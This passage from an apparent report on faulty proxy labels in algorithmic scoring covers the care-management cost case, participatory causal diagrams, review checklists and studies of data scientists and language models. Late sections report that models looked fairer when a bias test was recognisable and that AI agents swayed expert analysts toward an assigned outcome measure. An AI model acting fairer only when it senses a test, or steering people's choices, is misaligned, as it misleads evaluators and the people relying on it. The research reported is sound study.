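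One researcher assessed each model, and at least two others checked the answers. The team settled disagreements in working sessions and reports no measure of agreement between raters, so it is unclear whether two hospitals working independently would reach the same ratings. Wang and colleagues also had no patient data to confirm their concerns, and they found no study comparing how any of the four models performed for Black and white patients.

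Whether the labels are wrong depends on what the hospital wants. If it only wants to reduce readmissions, readmission is the target itself, but it becomes a proxy when the hospital uses the score to decide who most needs help after going home. The direction of the error is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues expect the label to underestimate risk for people who face barriers to care, but Black patients and poorer patients have above-average readmission rates, perhaps partly because they have poor access to follow-up care. A red rating does not establish the direction of the error, so the hospital would have to ask patients, or the nurses who visit them, what happens after discharge.

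### Drawing feedback loops

A checklist limits people to questions that somebody has already thought of. In *community-based system dynamics*, the people whom a system affects help to draw their own account of how a problem arises. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, propose using it before anyone chooses a label. It has three main products:

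1. A *causal loop diagram*. Participants name the quantities that matter and draw an arrow wherever they think one affects another. A plus sign means that the two rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls as the other rises.
2. A *stock-and-flow diagram*. Participants decide which quantities build up over time, such as the number of people with a loan, and what adds to them or drains them.
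3. A computer simulation. The group puts numbers on the arrows, compares the results with experience and tries out possible changes.

The published example is about credit. Repayments raise a group's average credit score, and defaults lower it. A higher average score brings the group more loans and therefore more borrowers.

Martin and colleagues discuss health spending only in hindsight, working back from the 2019 care-management audit to two assumptions behind the score. The first was that special programmes for high-risk patients would lower total costs. The second was that patients with more complex needs had spent more in the past, and that nothing else affected their spending. Martin and colleagues argue that African Americans with experience of the health system could have corrected the second assumption, and that this would probably have prevented the harm.

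They did not hold a workshop to test this. A group that did might draw a loop in which more care leads to more spending, a higher score, a better chance of a place on the programme and then more care. Suppose two people each have a need of 6. The person in group A receives 90% of the care she needs and spends $5,400, while the person in group B receives 60% and spends $3,600. Only the first reaches the programme's $4,500 cut-off. If her new nurse raises her share of needed care to 95%, she will spend $5,700 the next year, and the gap will grow from $1,800 to $2,100. A developer using a causal diagram without the loop would see the problem with spending, but not that the programme makes the records worse.

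Patients may know why they went without care but not that a company ranks them by their bills. Developers would have to tell them which label they plan to use, or the subject might never come up. A companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), argues that managers and engineers make important design decisions based on unstated theories about what causes a problem, and that any one person's theory is incomplete. The same must be true of participants' theories, so a finished diagram still needs checking against data. The method has been used for longer outside machine learning, in areas such as maternal health and food supply.

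### Reviewing the target before training

Committees that approve research or access to data could also require a justification for each proxy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) provides ten questions for these committees. *Representational veracity* is the paper's term for whether data still truthfully represent people and their conditions at the time of use, which may be long after collection.

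Reviewers ask the investigators what they want to measure, which proxy they have chosen and whether it works in every population where they will use the model. They also ask whether the proxy could reflect access, cost or referrals, and whether a negative label could mean that nobody did the test. Depending on the answers, the committee can restrict what the investigators claim, require more documentation or refuse approval. It does not have to prove that the proxy is wrong, because the investigators have to justify it.

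Adebamowo and colleagues argue that cost would have passed a conventional validity test in the care-management case. This is true of the accuracy test that the Society of Actuaries ran, but it is less convincing as a criticism of validity testing in general. A validity test checks whether a measure captures the intended concept, so cost passes if that concept is use of care and fails if it is need. The outcome therefore depends on whether somebody has written down "need" as the target, which investigators would have to do to answer the first of the ten questions.

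Adebamowo and colleagues illustrate their approach with published cases whose faults were already known. The questions fit those cases, but a committee reviewing the care-management score in 2015 might have accepted a confident answer that sick people cost more to treat. They acknowledge that many committees lack the necessary expertise. To limit the work, they reserve the full set of questions for studies that make claims about matters such as equity, public health or clinical use.

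One of its cases shows that patients can supply information missing from a standard label. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The model's severity scores accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the standard grades did.

### How data scientists choose a label

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they chose labels. Most started with the data they had and looked for something in it close enough to the concept they cared about. They weighed validity against accuracy, simplicity, cost and how easily others could reuse the model.

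Several were flexible about validity but strict about accuracy. One went ahead with a project only if the AUC reached 0.7. Another, trying to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Rules like these can favour the wrong label. In Allegheny County's housing score, the same threshold would have kept jail bookings and psychiatric admissions but dropped homelessness, even though housing does more to prevent homelessness than the other two.

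Participants could also recognise an access problem when asked to judge a label. In a hypothetical exercise, the interviewers suggested a long stay in the emergency department as a possible measure of how ill a patient was. One participant objected that crowding or understaffing could also cause a long stay.

The interviews describe faults that nobody had pointed out to the team beforehand. One participant was building a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic, and an early version predicted test results accurately. The participant then realised that the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, so the model might not work for everyone else. The model's accuracy did not reveal this problem, which is known as selective testing. The team could not find a solution and abandoned the project. The participant later learned of a biostatistics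 method that would have suited the data.

Another participant needed rules for identifying diseases in animals' medical records. A vet read the clinical notes to find animals that the rules had misclassified, and the participant changed the rules accordingly. They repeated this 20 to 30 times, until they were content with about 10% of diseases being wrong. Reading individual cases is a good way to find errors in existing records, but it would not have helped with an animal that had no record because its owner could not afford a vet.

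The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues are therefore better evidence than the hindsight examples that people can find an unknown fault. But participants described their own projects and could not report faults they had missed, so the interviews do not show how often a typical team would notice a bad label. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for validity before they start, because participants tended to relax their standards as a project went on.

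### Do reminders and training help?

An experiment can measure what practitioners miss. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information on a job application. About four-fifths were on a university course and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm and applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

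The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Three groups received data with a realistic fault, a sample of people who were not typical of the population.

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Faulty data | Comparison group |
| Sound data | Less biased predictions |
| Faulty data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they were less erratic and not because they were less biased |
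| Faulty data, the reminder and a plain guide to correcting the fault | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and the group did worse than those with only the reminder |

The clearest benefit came from better data. About a third of that benefit came from engineers putting in more effort when the data were good. The success of engineers who understood the guide is weaker evidence that the guide helped, because they may have been better engineers to begin with.

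The engineers' task in the experiment was probably easier than finding a proxy that measures access instead of need. A maths test is a sound measure of maths performance, so the engineers had the right label and only the sample was at fault. One group also had a guide that explained how to correct that fault. The researchers scored the predictions, so the results do not show how many engineers noticed the problem but failed to fix it.

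Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms, although only about 5% of the participants were Black or Latino. Engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved accuracy. A more varied team may therefore make better predictions, but it does not replace asking the people whom the records describe.

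Fairness toolkits are software for comparing a model's results between groups. Guerdan and colleagues cite research that found them of limited use in practice because they were designed for technical staff working alone, while real fairness work involved several departments. Most tools for data scientists also come into use only after someone has chosen the label, and Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two systems designed to help with that choice.

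### Language models as reviewers

Developers now ask language models to write prediction code, and the models may then decide what to predict and which records to use. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested how well 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic make these choices. The fault they tested for, which is related to faulty proxies, occurs when past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. Allegheny County dealt with this fault in its housing score by training only on people who had not received housing.

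Each language model received a description of the data and ten sample rows, then wrote code and explained it. Some requests also included a few sentences about how help could affect outcomes and when staff would use the score. The table shows how often the code dealt with the fault.

| Task | Six older models, no explanation | Five newer models, no explanation | Five newer models, with explanation |
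|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 99% |

The added sentences contained the sort of fact a caseworker could supply. The newer models almost always used that fact correctly, but without it they often failed to act on the problem. In 57% of the child welfare responses and 40% of the health care responses, a newer model mentioned the problem but did not correct it in the code. Many of those responses warned the user, but a developer who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

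The health care task also provides some evidence about faulty proxies, because the outcome was medical cost and the data came from the synthetic version of the care-management records. Zhang and Coston disguised the data by renaming the columns, altering the costs and inventing an Australian health network. They then read a separate set of responses from four of the older models to see whether any recognised the source. Of these 120 responses, 10 (about 8%) linked cost to historical differences in access. Claude Opus 4.8 made the link in 6 of 30 responses, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4 of 30, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano in none of their combined 60.

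Even those ten may have come from memory. Zhang and Coston counted them as possible signs that a model had recognised the study, and two of the Opus responses named a source. Among the newer models, 26% of health care responses named the original study, its authors or its data, compared with 1.6% of job training responses, though some of these were references to related work. The care-management audit is so well known that a warning about cost is weak evidence that a model would notice the same fault in, say, a county's transport records.

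Recognisable tests may also make models look fairer than they are. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 language models help distribute money to people who had appealed for it. When the appeals openly differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. Bias was small overall but several times greater when the test's purpose was disguised. Lukk measured bias by characteristics such as race and gender, not the use of a faulty proxy. The result is still a reason to test a language model on an unpublished case, such as an old scoring system whose fault is known only to the agency.

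Using a language model to run the allocation itself adds a further risk. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested models that allocate resources and found that recipients' initial labels misled some strong models, including GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 more closely followed the returns that recipients actually produced. Returns are not the same as need, and newer models may behave differently. But an agent that relies on its first description of each person could keep following a faulty record even after it receives better evidence.

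Human review may not catch a language model's poor choice of label. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favour. Of the expert analysts working with the agents, 92% chose the measure their agent had been told to favour. It would therefore be safer for analysts to write down the target before they consult a language model.

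A language model could still draft a causal diagram for other people to correct. The draft can include barriers that researchers have written about, such as transport and insurance, but it would miss an unanswered cancellation line at one clinic unless someone had supplied that detail. Clerks and patients who might know about such problems should therefore check the draft.

### Eight questions to ask before building a system

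An agency could ask the people in the second column these questions. Each answer should include an example and, ideally, a suggestion for how to check it.

| Question | Who may know | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| What should the score measure, and which recorded outcome does it predict? | The developer or vendor | The label is a different quantity from the target, such as cost in place of illness |
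| If two people need the same help, which of them would leave the smaller record, and why? | Nurses, community groups, patients | Poor access hides need, as in health spending |
| Could a blank or a zero mean that nobody checked, or that the record is held elsewhere? | Billing and data staff | Missing tests or private treatment look like good health |
| Could the service itself have caused this entry? | Booking clerks, patients | Failed cancellations count as missed appointments |
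| Does the record describe only this person or household? | Applicants, local officials | Shared electricity meters or borrowed phones distort estimates of poverty |
| Has help that people already receive changed the outcome? | Teachers, caseworkers | Pupils who are doing well because of extra support lose the money that pays for it |
| Who never appears in the records, and where could someone find them? | Outreach workers, people who have gone without the service | People without a phone, a doctor or a shelter place never get a score |
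| What will staff do to a person with a high score? | Front-line staff, service users | An accurate prediction makes access worse, as when clinics double-book likely absentees |
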